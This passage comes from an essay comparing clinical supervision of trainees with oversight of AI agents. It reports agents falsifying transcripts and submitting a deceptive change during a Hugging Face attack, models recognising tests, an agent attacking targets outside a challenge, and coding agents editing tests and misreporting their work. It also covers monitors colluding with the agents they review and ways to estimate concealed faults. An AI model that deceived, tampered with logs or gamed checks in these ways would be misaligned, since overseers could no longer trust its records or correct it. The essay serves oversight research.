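The two accounts of the tampering are hard to reconcile. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, whereas METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two organizations may have been referring to different logs or different attempts, but neither report makes this clear.

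METR's own findings also need some caution. Its three investigators had set out to examine the record directly, but many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read and report on them. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. When one agent submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could, but they accept that Sol probably made errors they missed.

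### Tests the model recognizes

Even a complete and accurate record of a test may be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere. If the model recognizes that it is probably being tested, it may behave differently, as a therapist may when she knows the session is being recorded. Monitoring both its reasoning traces and its actions doesn't solve this problem, because an accurate record of both would still be a record of unusual behavior.

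In Apollo Research's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. These figures count only awareness that a model puts into words, so the true rate for Astra may be higher. A model that writes shorter traces could recognize just as many tests but mention fewer of them.

Developers can make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks from its employees' past sessions and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tools. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. When a judge saw a simulated Astra run beside the original, it mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, and Sol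 in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for Astra's better behavior, but only if the models usually mention a test when they suspect one.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited its use more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation,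 these runs overstate the danger. But Astra could mistake a real environment for a simulated one. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

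## How far the clinical evidence applies to AI oversight

Someone who wants to apply the clinical evidence to AI could argue as follows:

1. Overseers often rely on accounts from the party they are judging.
2. Such accounts leave things out and get things wrong.
3. Independent observation finds what the accounts miss.
4. AI systems resemble trainees in the respects that cause these failures.
5. So overseers need independent checks on what AI systems report.

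The conclusion is right, but it hardly needs the comparison with trainees, because researchers have checked agents' reports against logs directly. In one sample of real coding work, more than a third of the reports contained a false or unsupported claim. The comparison with trainees is more useful for choosing remedies, because psychotherapy trainers have tried some that AI developers are only beginning to test. But even if trainees and models make similar mistakes, a remedy that helps trainees by easing their shame may do nothing for a model whose mistakes have another cause.

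### Why overseers fall back on reports

A clinical supervisor relies on the trainee's account because she often has no other evidence. A company that runs a coding agent has a log of every command, so an engineer might object that relying on the agent's report is unnecessary and lazy.

Checking takes time. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them. A BMJ article (2026) objects that this adds work for clinicians who are already at the limits of their time and attention. In one experiment with simulated patients, described below, physicians took about 60% as long to review an AI system's consultation as physicians in an earlier study took to hold one. If checking an agent's code took a similar share of the time needed to write it, a careful user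 would lose more than half of the time the agent saved. Many users will read the agent's summary instead of checking its code.

Overseers in both fields rely on reports, but for different reasons. A clinic that wants to rely on them less has to record more sessions, whereas a company that uses agents already has the records and needs a way to decide which to read.

The public also depends on AI developers' accounts of their own models. Davies and Bearman point out that published figures on how well monitors can read a model's reasoning come largely from the developers' private evaluations, which outsiders can't reproduce without the traces. Developers have some good reasons to keep traces private, such as preventing competitors from training models on them. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators work inside the companies, or that an independent verification body repeat the comparison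 with deeper access. Developers sometimes disclose unfavorable results voluntarily. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces had become less informative, and Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon model "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones. But outsiders can't tell whether those were the worst results.

### Omissions that favor the reporter

Nearly all trainees admit to withholding something from their supervisors, and most studies find that therapists overrate their own work. One could reply that a report is supposed to leave things out, and that a user who asked an AI agent for a summary doesn't want the full log.

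That reply is not enough, because in both fields the errors in reports tend to flatter the reporter, as when coding agents overstate what their work achieved. If the omissions were random, a summary that dropped half the details would still mention about half of the serious mistakes, and the supervisor could ask about the rest.

A stronger reply is that AI systems' reports are improving fast. In OpenAI's coding tests, Astra misrepresented its work much less often than Sol did. If that continues, checking every report may become a waste of effort. But OpenAI could measure the improvement only by comparing the models' reports with what they had done. A user who read only the reports might not be able to tell whether they had become more honest or more persuasive. Better reports are a reason to check a smaller share of them, but some checks are still needed to establish that the reports are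 better.

### Reviewers who have the whole record

The claim that independent observation finds what reports miss needs more qualification. Clinical trials have not clearly shown that observation makes trainees more competent than verbal reports do. With AI, even a reviewer who has the full record may not improve on the system's work.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an arrangement modeled on how physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their system, a version of Google's AMIE, asks a patient about symptoms and medical history by text but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or advice. It then writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and decides whether to send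 the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with the AI system, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same rules. The reviewing physicians did not know which of the three had spoken to the patient. The leading diagnosis matched the correct answer in 81.7% of the AI system's cases, 53.3% of the early-career physicians' and 63.3% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', according to an automated comparison.

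The reviewers' edits improved the AI system's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and the third group's in ten. Some of this difference is expected, since a reviewer has less to correct when the draft is usually right. But the AI system's drafts still left plenty to correct in other respects. Independent physicians approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the AI system's cases, and their usual complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

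The transcript also lacked information that nobody had asked for. The AI system covered 64.2% of the "red flag" symptoms that examiners considered important, more than either human group. A reviewer could see from the transcript that a question was missing, much as a supervisor can hear a trainee move on to the homework, but neither can learn from the record what the patient would have answered.

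The reviewers were using an unfamiliar procedure with simulated patients, and Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Still, it suggests that supervising a junior colleague is an imperfect model for overseeing a system that may be better at the task than its overseer. A senior therapist can usually recognize a beginner's mistake when she hears it. An overseer without that advantage may be more useful checking whether the system did what it reported than second-guessing its judgment, because checking a claim against a log takes less expertise.

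Reading the system's account can even make a reviewer's judgment worse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students saw misleading explanations written by AI. Their diagnoses became less accurate than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. A reviewer could reduce this risk by reading the record before the report, but would lose much of the time a summary is meant to save.

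Using a second model as the monitor avoids the problem of tired readers, but the check may not be independent. Davies and Bearman list collusion between the monitor and the model among the documented ways that trace monitoring can fail. The result can be misleading even if the collusion isn't deliberate. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. A check is fully independent only if the agent can't alter the record and the reader doesn't share the agent's blind spots. Clinical supervisors can also share a trainee's blind spots, particularly when they taught the trainee the habits they are now assessing.

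### How trainees and AI systems differ

Trainees and models have some of the same reasons to report badly on their work. Both may describe it afterward to someone whose approval has mattered, and both may be unable to tell that they did it badly. The first difference is that these reasons have different causes in trainees and in models.

A trainee who keeps quiet may be ashamed, or afraid for her reference and her career. The same behavior in a model can be explained without assuming shame or fear. If graders preferred reports of finished work, training made such reports more likely, and the tendency is largely in place before the user types anything. A trainee can also decide that her new supervisor is safer to talk to than the last one, whereas a model has usually learned nothing about the person it is reporting to, and a month of kindness from a user doesn't change its training.

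A model's honesty can still depend heavily on how a task is worded. In one test, Astra occasionally falsified data labels, but never when the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. Overseers should test which conditions improve a model's honesty rather than assume that whatever reassures a nervous trainee will work.

Training also lets developers try to change the cause of misreporting directly and measure the result over thousands of runs, which clinical supervisors cannot do. The result, good or bad, can then reach every user. One trainee's habit of hiding mistakes is confined to that trainee, but a flaw in a popular model affects everyone who uses it for the same kind of work.

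Developers can also repeat a task, which no supervisor can do with a session. In the invented case of the agent that changed a test so that a faulty refund calculation would pass, developers could run the same job 200 times and count how often the agent edits the test and how often its report mentions the edit. They could also investigate why a report omitted the edit. If the software had dropped it when summarizing the agent's earlier work, the developers could restore the missing lines and ask for a new report. If the new report mentions the edit, the lost information probably caused the omission. If it doesn't, ignorance is a much less likely explanation. The closest clinical method is to play a trainee the recording of her session and ask what she was thinking, but by then she also knows what her supervisor has heard.

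Some work can't be repeated safely. If an agent emailed a customer or changed a live database, rerunning the task would do so again. Developers therefore have to simulate the agent's environment, and the agent may recognize the simulation. Even complete logs help less than they seem to, because many are too long for people to read.

The other major difference is that an overseer can often read part of a model's reasoning, while a clinical supervisor knows a trainee's private thoughts only through what she says about them. Monitors have generally caught more problems with these reasoning traces than with actions alone. This gives AI oversight an advantage, but the advantage is shrinking as models do more reasoning without writing it down. If a company stops checking actions because the traces are informative, a single change of model could leave it relying on the model's own reports, as supervisors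 usually rely on their trainees'.

### Entrustment and where the analogy fails

Several writers on medical AI compare AI systems with junior clinicians. Henry Bair, a resident physician, argues that hospitals should treat automated workflows as they treat trainees, who do real work under supervision and are accountable for it. *AI-PACE* (2026), a framework for teaching medical students about AI, advises clinicians to assess AI outputs "as they would a junior colleague's work".

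The more developed versions use the idea of entrustment from medical education. Medical educators break a doctor's job into units called entrustable professional activities, such as taking a history. A student first observes the activity, then does it under direct supervision, then with a supervisor further away, and eventually alone. Supervisors trust a student with an activity in a particular setting, so a student may take a history unsupervised in one clinic and need close supervision in another.

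*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that educators judge AI tools by three qualities they look for in trainees: ability, integrity (which includes transparency and honesty) and benevolence, meaning that the tool's behavior fits ethical principles. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to patient care, arguing that hospitals should never grant a system autonomy in advance and should widen its role only as evidence accumulates. Even after convincing evidence of safe and stable behavior, the system would act only in clearly defined cases and under continued supervision.

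Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, sort the uses of AI in medical schools into six levels, ordered by how much damage an unreviewed error would do rather than by how advanced the technology is. At level 1, a system formats and summarizes low-stakes material, and a person reviews it. At level 5, it informs serious judgments, for example by summarizing evidence about a student for the committee that judges their competence. Level 5 requires local testing, an audit trail, an accountable person, and a way to appeal. Level 0 covers what schools should not hand over to AI at all, such as unreviewed decisions about grades or admissions.

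Patil and colleagues also explain where the comparison with trainees fails. Trust in a trainee grows because she learns from supervision and remains morally accountable for what happens. An AI system, they write, does not learn from a supervisor's correction, is not accountable, and may get worse without warning when its developer updates it.

This objection is correct, and it means that about half of what entrustment involves in a hospital doesn't apply to AI. A supervisor who lets a resident work alone relies on what she has seen the resident do, on the resident's conscience, and on the expectation that the resident has learned from earlier corrections. An overseer of an AI system can rely only on the record of its past performance. Developers may use corrections to train a later version, but a doctor who corrects an error can't assume that the system will avoid it the next day.

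A supervisor can have a much better record of an AI system's past performance than of a trainee's, however. To apply Gin and colleagues' criterion of integrity, for example, a supervisor has to form an impression of a trainee's honesty from a handful of sessions. With an AI system, a hospital can compare 200 randomly chosen reports with the log. If all 200 are accurate, the true rate of inaccurate reports is probably no higher than about 1.5% (by a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of reports checked). The estimate holds only for that version and that kind of work, and it assumes that the checkers would notice an inaccuracy. After an update, the hospital has to check a new sample.

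Entrustment also raises the question of who is fit to supervise. *AI-PACE* says that educators must judge both whether an AI system deserves trust and whether a trainee has enough clinical judgment to evaluate its output. Many trainees seem to be evaluating AI output without preparation. In a survey cited in *AI as Teammate*, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees used AI tools for tasks such as clinical decisions and research, while 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

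All these frameworks are proposals. They give sensible reasons for expanding a system's role slowly, but they don't show that a hospital using six levels would catch more errors than one using two.

### Safer conditions for admitting mistakes

Clinical supervisors are often advised to make it less risky to admit mistakes, but the experimental evidence for this advice comes from AI. OpenAI's confession training, in which admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the original task, modestly improved a model's honesty.

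The clinical remedy of making it safe to admit mistakes and asking specific questions also applies to AI, but the developer has to provide the safety. A supervisor can promise a trainee that an admission won't count against her, and the trainee can judge whether to believe it. A user can type the same promise to a model, but the developer controls the rewards that shaped the model's reports. Users can still ask specific questions, as clinical supervisors do. Asking "Did you change any test files?" takes little effort and often gets a true answer, although a reassuring reply still needs checking if much depends on it. Neither safety nor specific questions will help much with mistakes the trainee or model hasn't detected.

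### Reviewing work without warning

A supervisor who records every session and picks one to review afterwards gets a fairer sample than one who lets the trainee choose. This remedy transfers well to AI oversight because logs of agents' work already exist. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and sampling real work after the fact may solve this problem because there is no test to recognize.

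The larger volume of work also makes it easier to sample rare failures. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one run out of 1,000. Examining 100 runs at random gives a reviewer about a 10% chance of including a bad one, and examining 3,000 raises the chance to 95%. An intern who holds 35 sessions a month would need about seven years to reach 3,000, while a company with many agents may log that many runs in a day.

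People can't read 3,000 long transcripts, so a monitor has to do most of the reading. People then need to check a random sample of the runs it cleared as well as the runs it flagged, because the flagged runs alone show how many alarms were false but not what the monitor missed.

The deterrent effect of random review may not carry over to AI agents. A trainee who knows that her supervisor might play the recording of any session has a reason to ask the difficult question every time. But during the Hugging Face incident, agents that wrongly expected a scorer to check their transcripts tried to falsify the record, as people facing inspection sometimes do. An overseer therefore shouldn't count on a warning to improve an agent's conduct, and should keep the log where the agent can't reach it. Random review also happens after the event, so an action that would do serious damage at once, such as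 deleting a customer's data, has to be checked before the agent takes it.

### Teaching therapists to rate themselves

If therapists misjudge their own work because they don't know what a technique looks like from outside, practice at observing might make their reports more accurate. Aaron Hogue, a psychologist who studies treatment for adolescents, has tested this in two trials. Researchers normally train observers with many hours of practice and regular meetings, which few clinics can afford. *Measurement training and feedback system for implementation of evidence-based treatment* (Hogue, Bobek and colleagues, 2019) describes a cheaper version that takes about 20 minutes a week online. Therapists read short descriptions of a few techniques and watch a scene of five to eight minutes in which actors play the clients. They rate how much the therapist on screen used each technique, then immediately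 see the experts' scores.

*Online Training of Community Therapists in Observational Coding of Family Therapy Techniques* (Hogue, Porter and colleagues, 2021) followed 48 therapists from nine clinics through 32 weekly exercises. In each exercise, the therapists rated five techniques from 0 to 4, though only three appeared in the scene. The table compares their ratings with the experts' scores.

| Weeks | Therapists who did at least one exercise | ICC with experts' scores | Ratings wrong by two points or more |
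|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 44 | 0.00 | 515 |
| 9–16 | 43 | −0.06 | 335 |
| 17–24 | 35 | 0.26 | 313 |
| 25–32 | 24 | 0.64 | 147 |

Agreement stayed poor for 24 weeks and then became good. Dropout doesn't explain the jump, because the 24 therapists who took part to the end showed almost the same pattern. But each block used different scenes, and an ICC depends on how varied the material is, so the last eight weeks may have been easier to rate. Dropout does explain part of the fall in large errors, because only about half as many therapists were doing the exercises by the end. The number of large errors per active therapist fell from about 12 to six. When the researchers tested for a trend in accuracy across all 13 techniques, they found no significant improvement. Only the techniques for getting family members to interact in the session improved significantly.

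The therapists were also too generous to the person on screen. They rated nine of the 13 techniques significantly higher than the experts did, and they often saw techniques that weren't there. When a scene contained no attempt to explore how family members relate to each other, as opposed to what they are arguing about, therapists correctly marked this as absent only 15% of the time. They had no reputation to protect here. It seems, then, that some of the inflation in therapists' reports comes from a loose idea of what counts as using a technique, and would remain if every trainee felt perfectly safe. (The therapists on screen were experts in a training video, though, so viewers may have expected to see a lot.)

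More importantly, practice on videos seems to improve therapists' reports of their own sessions. *Pilot Trial of Online Measurement Training and Feedback in Family Therapy* (2022) gives the main results of the same trial, which covered 84 therapists and 185 clients. Therapists submitted recordings of their sessions along with their own ratings, which became substantially more reliable and accurate during training. The therapists began to report using less family therapy, while observers found no increase in its use. The researchers think the reported decrease probably reflects more accurate reporting. All the therapists received the training, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

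Half of the clinics in that trial also had monthly meetings with an outside expert, which made no difference to accuracy. *Training Community Therapists in Core Elements of CBT and Family Therapy* (2023) reports a second trial, in which 42 therapists did 25 weeks of exercises. Some of them also received feedback on their reported use of the techniques and expert consultation about it, and that group became better at rating both the videos and their own sessions. The two results may be compatible, because everyone in the first trial received feedback and only the consultation varied. The second trial combined the two, so the feedback could have made the difference, but neither trial tested the effect of feedback separately.

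Brief instruction seems to help much less. Schriger and colleagues note that clinicians' ratings still agreed poorly with direct observation after the half-hour of training in the FACTS trial. Repeated practice with immediate correction may be what helps, although only half of the therapists in the 2021 study were still doing the exercises in the last eight weeks.

An AI version of this remedy would compare a model's reports on thousands of tasks with the logs and reward the reports that match. Models won't drop out, and software can check many of the claims easily. The main danger, as with confessions, is that the model may learn to make false claims that the checker misses. Therapists in Hogue's trials had less reason to game the exercise. Under the plan for the first trial, supervisors would see only clinic-wide averages, and therapists would decide whether to share their own figures.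 A clinic that used the self-ratings to decide promotions might well lose some of the benefit.

The trials also show that honest reporting does not guarantee good work. In the first trial, therapists described their sessions more accurately but treated families much as before. In the second, therapists trained in cognitive behavioral therapy used its techniques somewhat more, but those trained in family therapy did not. A developer who teaches an agent to report that it skipped six files should likewise expect it to keep skipping files until something else changes. The user is still better off, because she knows which files to read.

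### Estimating the faults that nobody found

An overseer who has both reports and independent reviews can use the overlap between them to estimate how much both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the number of tagged fish that turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a company's agents complete a batch of tasks, and their own reports flag 12 faults. Reviewers who have not seen the reports examine the same tasks and flag 15. Six faults appear in both lists. The company therefore knows of 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 faults. The reports mentioned six of the 15 faults that the reviewers found, or 40%. If the reports also mentioned 40% of all the faults, then 12 is 40% of the total:

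total = (12 × 15) / 6 = 30

About nine faults remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of five would have given a total of 36 faults, and an overlap of seven about 26.

The calculation assumes that the two sources err independently, so that reviewers are equally likely to find a fault whether or not it appears in a report. A company can easily violate this assumption by letting reviewers read the reports first. If that led them to confirm ten of the reported faults instead of six, and they still flagged 15 in all, the estimate would fall to 18. The company would know of 17 faults, so it would believe that it had missed only one.

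Concealment is a harder problem because it can make the estimate too low even when the reviewers work separately. Suppose that 20 of the faults are open, meaning the agents don't tend to hide them. The reports flag 12 of these, the reviewers find ten, or half, and six appear in both lists. The other faults are concealed. The agents never report them, and the reviewers find five. The company sees the same figures as before, with 12 faults reported, 15 found by the reviewers and six in both lists. The true total depends on how hard the concealed faults are to find.

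| Share of concealed faults that reviewers find | Concealed faults | All faults | Faults nobody found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, the same as for open faults | 10 | 30 | 9 |
| 25% | 20 | 40 | 19 |
| 10% | 50 | 70 | 49 |

The top row matches the estimate, so concealment in the reports does not by itself make the estimate wrong. The estimate is wrong when agents leave out the same faults that reviewers tend to miss, which might happen if an agent disguised a change to the code or falsified a log entry. In the bottom row, the company believes it has missed nine faults when it has missed 49.

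The company can't work out from the two lists which row it is in, so it needs to measure separately how well its reviewers find hidden faults. It could do this by planting some. If the reviewers find only two of 20 disguised changes that the company planted, their detection rate for concealed faults is nearer to 10% than to 50%, and the five they found in the real work may be five of about 50. Clinical trainers can run a similar test by having an actor mention suicide in a recorded session and checking whether a supervisor notices that the trainee didn't follow it up. In both cases the planted faults have to be as well hidden as the real ones, which is hard to ensure because nobody has seen the best-hidden real ones.
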